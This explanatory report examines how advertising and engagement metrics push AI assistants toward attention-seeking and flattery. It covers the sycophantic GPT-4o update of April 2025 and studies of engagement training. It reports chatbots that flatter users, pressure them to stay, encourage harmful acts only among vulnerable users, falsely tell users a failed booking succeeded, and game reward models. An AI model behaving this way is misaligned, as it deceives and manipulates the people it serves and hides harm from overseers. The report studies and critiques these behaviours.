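*Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain* reports that 27% of respondents to the Zappi survey said they would become less willing to use personalization at all if assistants introduced ads. Another 25% said they would keep the assistant's memory but opt out of ad targeting. People often say they will change their privacy settings and then don't, so the real numbers are probably lower.

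The first group would get less useful answers and less personal ads, which would weaken both the third and fourth links in the argument. The second group would keep the better answers, but the company would have to rely on contextual ads. OpenAI would lose more from this than Google or Meta, which could still build profiles from years of searches, videos and likes.

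## Why advertising rewards time spent

The claim that ads make assistants seek attention depends on what a company gains when someone sends one more message. For an ad-funded assistant, the earlier profit formula becomes simpler if r stands for the average ad revenue per message:

monthly profit per user = m × (r − c)

Here m is the number of messages a month and c is still the cost per answer. Each additional message adds to profit as long as r is larger than c. If r is smaller, the company has a reason to discourage use.

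Suppose the average message earns 0.4 cents from ads and costs 0.1 cents to answer. (The figures in this and later worked examples are made up.) Each extra message then adds 0.3 cents of profit. If someone goes from 100 messages a month to 200, the company's monthly profit from that person doubles from 30 to 60 cents, whether or not the extra messages did them any good. In practice, the margin may be thin or negative. At the $3 billion annual pace that OpenAI reported after Cyber Monday 2026, ChatGPT's ads earn only about 0.14 cents per message from an average user who sends five a day.

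### What extra messages do for a subscription

A subscriber pays the same fee however many messages they send, so each message is only a cost that month. More use can still pay off if it makes people less likely to cancel. Over the whole subscription:

lifetime margin = (P − m × c) ÷ (1 − s)

P is the monthly fee and s is the share of subscribers who renew each month. Dividing by 1 − s multiplies the monthly margin by the expected length of the subscription. If 10% of subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber stays ten months.

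Suppose the fee is $20 and an answer costs 1 cent, more than in the ad example because subscribers get a larger model.

| | 100 messages a month | 200 messages, same renewal | 200 messages, higher renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost of answers | $1 | $2 | $2 |
| Monthly renewal | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Expected length | 10 months | 10 months | 16.7 months |
| Lifetime margin | $190 | $180 | $300 |

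Doubling this person's use costs the company an extra $1 a month. The company breaks even if the renewal rate rises to about 90.5%, so a small drop in cancellations would justify the cost.

Engagement can add more profit with a subscription than with ads. If the free user in the first example also stayed for 16.7 months instead of ten, the company's total profit from that person would rise by $7, from $3 to $10, compared with a gain of $110 from the subscriber.

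But the subscription company gains only if the extra use leads people to renew. Heavy users may renew more often simply because they have more work for the assistant to do. In that case, getting a light user to chat for longer would raise costs without making them more likely to renew. The cheapest way to keep a subscriber is to solve their problem in a few messages.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published six months before the ad test, follows much the same reasoning. The company said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for, and that helpful answers would lead them to subscribe "for the long haul". It also tracked whether they came back each day, week or month. Keeping subscribers was still a challenge for OpenAI in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

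### Feeds, searches and sales

The first formula treats all ad revenue alike, but what a company gains from a longer conversation depends on what advertisers pay for.

| Source of income | What brings in money | Value of a longer conversation | Other temptations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed ads | Ads seen while scrolling | Rises with time | Make it hard to stop |
| Search ads | Clicks from people who may buy | Low, unless it leads to another shopping question | Make ads look better than the unpaid results |
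| Commissions | Completed purchases | High before a sale, low after it | Push people to buy, or to buy something more expensive |

Advertising rewards time spent most directly in feeds. *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study of teenagers' privacy and safety settings, describes how ad-supported social media prolongs use with autoplay, notifications and recommendations that always offer another item.

With search ads, a short conversation can be worth more than a long one. Suppose each answer costs the company 0.1 cents. If someone asks three questions about tents and sees an ad that earns 3.2 cents, the company makes 2.9 cents. If someone else sends 40 messages about a film and sees no ads, the company loses 4 cents. Osmundson (2026) reported in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads, Advertisers Still Don't Know What 'Good' Looks Like* that advertisers were paying between $3 and $22 per click. Even a $3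 click would pay for 3,000 answers in this example.

Search companies can gain from wasting people's time. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave some Bing users very poor results during a test. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, so revenue per query must have risen by roughly 18%. People had to search again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked better next to the bad results.

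Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft compared the gain from making Bing worse to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere. They recommended that Bing judge changes mainly by sessions per user, meaning how often people come back to search, and try to reduce queries per session as long as people still find what they need.

Google's managers had a similar argument in February 2019. *Re: Getting ridiculous*, an email thread that became an exhibit in Google's antitrust trial, compares the company to a factory where revenue is price times quantity. The ads team worked on the price, and finance and ads staff wanted the search team to do more to increase the quantity, meaning the number of queries. A search executive, Shashi Thakur, replied that helping people finish a task efficiently could reduce queries at first but bring people back more often later.

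That month Google declared a "Code Yellow", an internal emergency over search revenue, and moved engineers from Search and Chrome to find out why query growth had slowed. Ben Gomes, then head of search, wrote in a draft email that his team could easily increase queries in "user negative ways", such as turning off spelling correction. He testified that Google would never do this. According to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023), he and the head of advertising later agreed to stop using queries as a metric. But in emails from May 2019, published by the Justice Department (2023), executives were still discussing how to win queries back and how much harm to the user experience they would accept.

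These documents show commercial pressure on a search team and some resistance to it, but they don't show that Google deliberately made its results worse. A company that puts ads below its assistant's answers could also be tempted to make those answers worse, since a vague answer about tents might make a tent ad more useful. But repeated questions would cost the company more than repeated searches cost a search engine.

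ChatGPT's ads are mostly like search ads. AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that OpenAI tells advertisers people arrive with clear goals, and that since August it has offered campaigns that aim for clicks likely to lead to a purchase. Advertisers can also pay per thousand views, which gives OpenAI more reason to want people to send extra messages. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual format that can appear while people wait for ChatGPT to make an image. This format is closer to a banner ad, because the person may not be looking for anything to buy.

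A sales commission can reward a company for continuing a conversation with anyone who might still buy, although the company earns nothing more once the sale is complete. Lagonsin (2026), in *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout*, reported that OpenAI planned to charge Shopify merchants 4% on purchases made inside ChatGPT, which would be $12 on a $300 tent. If an answer costs 0.1 cents, one more message would cover its cost by raising the chance of that sale by only 1 in 12,000. OpenAI has since ended the first version of its checkout and lets merchants use their own, according to The Keyword.

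### Competition for attention

Competition can strengthen these temptations rather than protect users from them. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models free platforms that earn more when they get more attention. Each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. In the model, a more addictive service gives people less benefit for any given amount of time but makes them want each additional minute more. Infinite scrolling and intrusive notifications are possible examples of features that make a service more addictive.

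People see how addictive each platform is, decide which ones to join and divide their time among them. A platform that is too addictive puts people off joining, but among the platforms they do join, people spend more time on the more addictive ones.

One formula that fits the model is:

benefit = 1 − e^(−(a − d))

Here a is the hours a person spends on a platform, and d is how addictive the platform is, measured as the extra hours the person needs to get the same benefit. Suppose someone has two hours a day for such services and no better use for the time. If two platforms both set d at zero, each gets one hour. If one raises d to 0.2, it gets 1.1 hours and its rival gets 0.9. The rival then has a reason to raise its own d. Both stop at about 0.51, where the person would be equally well off leaving one of them.

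| Market | Addictiveness | Hours per platform | User's total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One free platform | 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Two free platforms that compete | 0.51 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Two free platforms that agree not to be addictive | 0 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Two platforms that charge a flat fee | 0 | 1 | 0.47 after fees |

The two competing platforms end up with an hour each, the same as if neither were addictive, but the user loses almost 40% of the benefit. A single platform already gets both hours, so it gains nothing by being addictive. If people have much more time to spare, competition can help them instead. A monopolist would then make its service more addictive until it was barely worth joining, whereas competitors would risk losing users who can do without them.

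Flat fees remove the incentive to be addictive, but the user in this example is still worse off than with the competing free platforms, because the fees hurt them more than the addictiveness did. The result also assumes that people pay a single fee, however much they use the service. The model has no monthly renewals, so it leaves out the reason subscription companies have to seek engagement.

Some of the model's assumptions fit assistants well. Basic versions are free, and people can use several assistants. In the model, platforms would not be addictive if people could join only one, because each would compete to be the one worth choosing. People's time is also limited. They spend only about five minutes a day in generative AI apps, by the earlier estimate, but assistants compete for that time with feeds, games and other activities.

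The model leaves out the cost of serving people, which is small for a feed but not for an assistant. If ads earn more than answers cost, the conclusion doesn't change, because profit still rises with attention. If ads earn less, the company would want people to leave sooner. A company whose ads pay only on shopping questions might try to attract more of those questions and cut off long conversations about anything else.

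People also can't easily see in advance how addictive an assistant will be. A chatbot may seem helpful in the first week and become a habit later, and its maker can change it at any time. This weakens the main restraint in the model, which is that people avoid joining a service they expect to regret using.

### Growth targets without ads

OpenAI was trying to increase daily use before ChatGPT had any ads. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Since early 2023, the company had been tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which some employees found controversial at the time.

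Investors give even an unprofitable company a reason to seek more users. Newsday reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was worth $500 billion, made no profit and had committed to spending more than $1 trillion on computing. It had 800 million weekly users, so that valuation came to $625 per user. If investors had valued the company only by its number of users, 5% more users would have added $25 billion. Investors also consider revenue, costs and technology, but $625 is far more than the $2.50 a year that ChatGPT's ads earn per user.

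OpenAI may already have been planning ads when it set the target, since it began testing them about four months later. Growth goals at a company that had ruled out ads would be better evidence that investor pressure alone can produce them. The target was also for daily users rather than messages. Someone who asks one question a day counts as a daily user, so such a goal rewards reminders and useful habits more than long conversations.

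Companies may also pursue engagement because it is easier to measure than whether they have helped someone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that people's regret over time spent online has causes deeper than any one platform's incentives. They compare a platform to a party host who keeps refilling the bowls that guests empty. The host may believe he is serving more salad when the guests are eating chips they would rather avoid. On this view, a well-meaning company with no ads could make the same mistake if it judged its assistant only by how much people use it.

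### When seeking engagement loses money

An assistant that wastes people's time may also lose users. Suppose a free user sends 100 messages a month, each message earns 0.3 cents in profit, and 95% of such users stay from one month to the next. The average user stays for 20 months and earns the company $6. A redesign raises use to 120 messages a month but makes people trust the assistant less, so only 93% stay each month. Profit per user rises to 36 cents a month, but the average user now leaves after about 14 months, and the total falls to $5.14. A drop in monthly retention to 94% would have cancelled out the gain.

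Ads can drive people away in the same way. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that intrusive ads caused negative reactions and reduced engagement. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that showing many ads raised revenue at first but lost users over time. Distrust can also reduce the value of the users who stay. Ji and colleagues point out that a business user who worries about ads may leave out details of how their company works, and so get worse advice.

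A company can easily miss these losses because the extra messages show up within days, while people may take months to leave. A two-week test could therefore favour the redesign. Some people won't leave at all, much as worse results drove few people away from Bing in the earlier search experiment.

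## How engagement goals enter training and product design

An assistant can come to seek engagement without anyone instructing it to. The company chooses a measure, such as thumbs-up clicks, return visits or conversation length, then either trains the model to raise it or uses it as a test that new versions must pass before release. Both methods carry habits that raise the measure into the next version, including some that nobody intended.

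### Reward models and A/B tests

Developers start with a model that can already write fluent text and train it on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. The model writes replies to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely.

People can't rate every reply, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. They show people two replies, A and B, and ask which is better. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, and training adjusts the scores so that this formula fits people's choices:

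chance that people prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A reward model scores replies to predict which ones people will prefer. If replies A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is 73%. The main model then learns to write replies with high scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how this process can make a model agree with users more. If people tend to choose replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to give agreement higher scores, and training produces more of it, even when the user is wrong.

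In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with a group that keeps the old one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each test lasts a week, and each group usually gets 10% of the traffic. Meta measures breadth, which is roughly how regularly the average person uses the characters, and depth, which is the amount of use among people who use them at all. If people in the old group use the characters on an average of 2 days that week and people in the new group on 2.1, breadth has risen by 5%.

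A/B tests can push an assistant towards engagement even if its training never rewards engagement. Suppose engineers make eight versions that happen to differ in tone, and the company tests them on users and always releases the one with the most return visits. After several rounds, the assistant will have whatever tone brings people back. Several rounds could happen within about a year, the time in which OpenAI released five major updates to one model, GPT-4o.

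### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was its default model. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over April 24 and 25, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. OpenAI found that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

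OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. On May 2, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

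An example with made-up scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model can write an honest reply or a flattering one. Each reply's combined score is a weighted average of its two rewards.

| Reply | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Combined, thumbs count for 20% | Combined, thumbs count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

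Training favours the flattering reply over the honest one once thumbs ratings count for more than about 43% of the total reward. Below that level, training still favours the honest reply, so several small changes can each seem harmless but together make training favour flattery.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, and they didn't catch the problem. The model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts covering skills such as maths, coding and chat. The small group of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and released the model. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

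Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, report that return visits had become an important measure at the company by then. Four of the employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the replies of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it checks in A/B tests, but neither of its accounts includes this result.

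The two versions also differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. A member of that team said HH felt off, and the Times describes the model as too eager to keep conversations going.

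By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't working as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But the restored version, from late March, was among the versions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

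Users' choices had also shaped GPT-4o long before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI trained the model. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two replies and asked which was better, and OpenAI trained the model on the answers. Early versions trained heavily this way were not much better at science or reasoning, but people loved them. Daily use rose, and one person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

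All of this happened at least nine months before ChatGPT carried ads. OpenAI therefore wasn't earning ad revenue from longer conversations, though it had other reasons to want growth.

### Training chatbots to keep people talking

By 2023, Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters, had openly optimised chatbots for engagement. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained small reward models on records of past chats. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, and another predicted whether the user would accept a reply or press the button for a different one. Without retraining the chatbot, the researchers had it write four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

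The researchers tested each reward model on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of a group without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

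The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. Avoiding replies that people disliked brought back about twice as many extra users but barely lengthened conversations. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance.

The paper's abstract obscures this. It reports conversations up to 70% longer, "which translates to" a retention gain of more than 30%. But in the test with that retention gain, conversations were only 17% longer, and the largest increase in conversation length among the paper's detailed results is 54%.

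*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined records from Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, and found that people who had very long conversations came back less often. This is a correlation, and people who like long chats may differ in other ways. Still, training an assistant to prolong conversations could be a mistake for a company that cares about retention.

Meta went further than Chai by retraining the model itself. Nie and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and repeated a cycle of releasing a version, collecting conversations, training new reward models, retraining the chatbot and running an A/B test. Most of the reward came from trained annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging. The researchers also predicted whether users would answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to select training examples.

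Meta released eight versions of the model between August 2024 and April 2025, and seven of them increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth. Over the whole project, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Some other skills got worse. On a test of hard maths problems, one version scored 50.5%, compared with 68% for the model Meta started from.

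The twelfth version in the series failed its A/B test, in which breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. On conversations from real users, a reward model had scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, far more often than usual. On conversations from internal testing, this win rate was only 43.7%. The chatbot had learned habits that raised its reward-model scores without pleasing people, such as using far more emojis. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning. This safeguard keeps the model's scores in line with engagement, but it doesn't check whether the engagement is good for users.

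Meta's work confirms on a much larger scale that companies can train chatbots for engagement. It concerns characters that Meta offers for entertainment, social connection and well-being, so it doesn't show that Meta trains its general assistant the same way.

### Learning to target vulnerable users

These A/B tests compare averages, which can hide harm to a small number of people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this risk using Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. They had other AI models play its users and rate its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, they trained it to write more replies like those with a thumbs-up and fewer like those with a thumbs-down.

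In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

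The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions, and encouraged them while giving everyone else sound advice. A simplified example shows why. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and the other 980 approve only of sound advice:

- Sound advice for everyone earns 980 thumbs-up.
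- Encouragement for everyone earns 20.
- Encouragement for the 20 and sound advice for the rest earns 1,000.

The third approach raises approval from 98% to 100%. A company that watched only the average would see a slight improvement.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change either. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored about the same before and after training. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on those tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the case of the failed bookings, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of their trips instead.

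Real users might not give such consistent feedback. The researchers also described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify, but they report that the result held without that description. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards.

Later evidence supports parts of the finding. In its account of the April update, OpenAI confirmed that thumbs-up data from real people can favour agreeable replies, but it didn't say whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who found that training models to be warm made them more sycophantic, especially when users revealed that they were vulnerable. This isn't a replication, because warmth training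 differs from rewarding thumbs-up clicks.

### Features that invite another message

Product teams can also increase engagement by adding features around the model. Most of these features have an ordinary use as well, so it is hard to tell whether they were added to increase engagement.

Many ChatGPT replies have ended with an offer such as "Would you like me to...". This saves typing if the person wants the next step, and otherwise it nudges them to keep going. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines posts from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Some users thought these offers were meant to maximise engagement, and one with health anxiety wrote that they made their anxiety worse. The researchers found the posts by searching for flattery and similar complaints, so the sample doesn't show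 how common this view is.

OpenAI has since cut back on such questions. GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted to make replies less cluttered. The change should also reduce the computing needed per reply.

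Meta's characters can add pictures to a conversation without being asked, when the model determines that an image would enrich it. Nie and colleagues say the purpose is to increase engagement. Breadth rose by 2.1% in the version that introduced this feature, though that version also included other improvements. Notifications can reach people even after they have closed the app. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that lists notifications among the features that might encourage addictive use.

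Personas can make a chatbot feel more like a companion. Meta lets people create and share characters with names and traits. It also trained its models to stay in character, and the rate at which they broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", which OpenAI presents as a way to give them more control.

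The companion app Character.AI has used this kind of attachment to discourage people from leaving. According to Shen and colleagues, people who tried to delete their accounts in 2025 saw a message that they would lose their characters, chats and "the love that we shared". Warning users about deleted data is useful, but mentioning love only makes it harder to leave.

An assistant that remembers its users can also have more of their views to agree with. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In December 2025, Altman nevertheless told employees that ChatGPT should emphasize personalization more.

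Even the speed of a reply can affect engagement. Irvine and colleagues found that a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3% and a two-second delay by 6%. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long one of its reasoning models thought before answering, explaining in its release notes that it had "observed users prefer faster responses". Less thinking also lowers inference costs. But users notice a delay immediately and may never find out that a longer one would have produced a better answer.

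### What companies do to limit the problem

After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to give expert testers' impressions more weight. It also promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B results looked good. A sycophancy test would probably have caught HH, whose flattery was obvious to the public within two days. The experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests that such a test could still miss a model that flatters or manipulates only a few people. To find those cases, a company would need to examine conversations with vulnerable users separately.

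OpenAI's stated alternative to time spent is "healthy engagement". A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a better target than conversation length, but targeting them would not have prevented the April release, because HH did well on that measure, according to the four employees. People may come back because an assistant solved their problem or because it praised them, and a count of return visits does not distinguish between the two.

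In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It could do this, for example, by asking people a month later whether they still thought an assistant's advice had been good. That would be slow, and many people wouldn't answer, so a company in a hurry would be tempted to go back to measuring clicks.

ChatGPT also encourages people to take breaks during long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the reminders but give no figures on whether people stop. A company could easily find out by turning the reminders off for a random group of users. It would need to measure more than session length, since someone who takes a break might return ten minutes later.

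There is better evidence that OpenAI made its models safer for people in distress. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, but GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. These tests measured how the model handled a crisis and did not measure whether it encouraged people to use it more.

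Many users found the safer model cold, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In his "Code Orange" message that October, Nick Turley wrote that the new version wasn't connecting with people. In December Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence.

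OpenAI then scheduled GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT for February 13, 2026. Only 0.1% of users still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026). That figure probably understates how many people liked its manner, because most users had been unable to choose it since August.

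## Whether engagement-seeking behaviour raises use and harms users

The Chai and Meta experiments showed that companies can train chatbots to hold people's attention. This is bad for users if they would rather have spent the extra time on something else, or if a chatbot that tries to please them gives them worse advice. The evidence comes mostly from companion apps and from experiments in which researchers changed a chatbot's behaviour.

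### Replies to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times with each of six popular apps.

In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. Some were complaints that the user was leaving too soon, and others hinted that the companion had something more to share. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, did this.

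The rates of pressure didn't consistently match how the apps made money. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which carried ads, had the highest rates, at 59% and 57%. But Chai also carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five, at 13.5%. Replika (31%) and Character.ai (26.5%) fell in between, and the researchers mention no ads in either. All five sold premium features, while Flourish did not.

To measure the effect of such replies, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these goodbyes and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

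| Companion's reply | Time stayed | Messages sent | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

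The paper's headline increase in engagement, of up to 14 times, applies to the number of messages, but the most effective reply kept people only about 80 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone came back the next day, which matters more to a company that sells subscriptions.

Curiosity helped explain why the "one more thing" reply kept people talking, and anger led people to answer the more forceful replies. Enjoyment did not seem to be why they stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many answered politely, as they might have answered a person.

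Companies have a reason to avoid cruder methods like pleading and coercion, which made people much more likely to want to quit. The teaser kept people longest without increasing their wish to quit, so resentment gives companies little reason to avoid it. However, these ratings came from people imagining an app, and users who saw the same teaser every night might tire of it.

General assistants don't usually beg people to stay. ChatGPT ends many replies with offers that are more like the teaser, but it at least tells the user what comes next.

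### Romance, voice and longer conversations

Some people also form strong attachments to general assistants. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages shared by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots or, in some cases, by their families. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers used another AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand.

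After the user or the chatbot sent a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, accounting for how far the conversation had already gone.

The link between romantic messages and longer conversations is only a correlation. Romantic messages may prolong a conversation, but people who already intend to chat for a long time may also be more likely to send them. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages. It could have been following the user's lead, even without any training to keep people talking.

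The group was also highly selected. Many participants came from a support group, and the researchers excluded records that showed no signs of delusion. These 19 cases therefore can't show how common chatbot failures are, but some of the failures were serious. Participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm in response to 56% of these messages and encouraged or facilitated it in response to about 10%. Lawsuits over harm to teenagers describe similar failures.

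*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI, found a much smaller effect on use among ordinary ChatGPT users. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one.

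The engaging voice added 36 seconds a day, or 11%, compared with the neutral voice. The effect might be larger outside a study. Participants had a daily target and received $100 for finishing the study, according to a companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), so many may have stopped each day once they met the target.

### Advice that takes the user's side

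A flattering assistant can harm users without taking up more of their time. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people ask AI for advice about a quarrel in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

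The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the affirming model were 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts, willingness to repair the relationship was 28% and 21% lower.

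When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering advice.

People still rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and they rated their likelihood of returning about 13% higher. The second rating reflects what people said they would do, but it fits the GPT-4o episode, in which users reportedly came back more often to the version that flattered them.

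The experiments had no neutral model, so some of the difference may come from the critical model making people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering model didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral model.

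The two results can both be true, because blame and perspective-taking are different from willingness to apologise. But they don't show how much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found was harm from flattery and how much was a benefit of being challenged. Some participants in the live experiment may also have been right not to apologise, since nobody had heard the other side.

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model, without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering model. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging model were more likely to mention objective advice.

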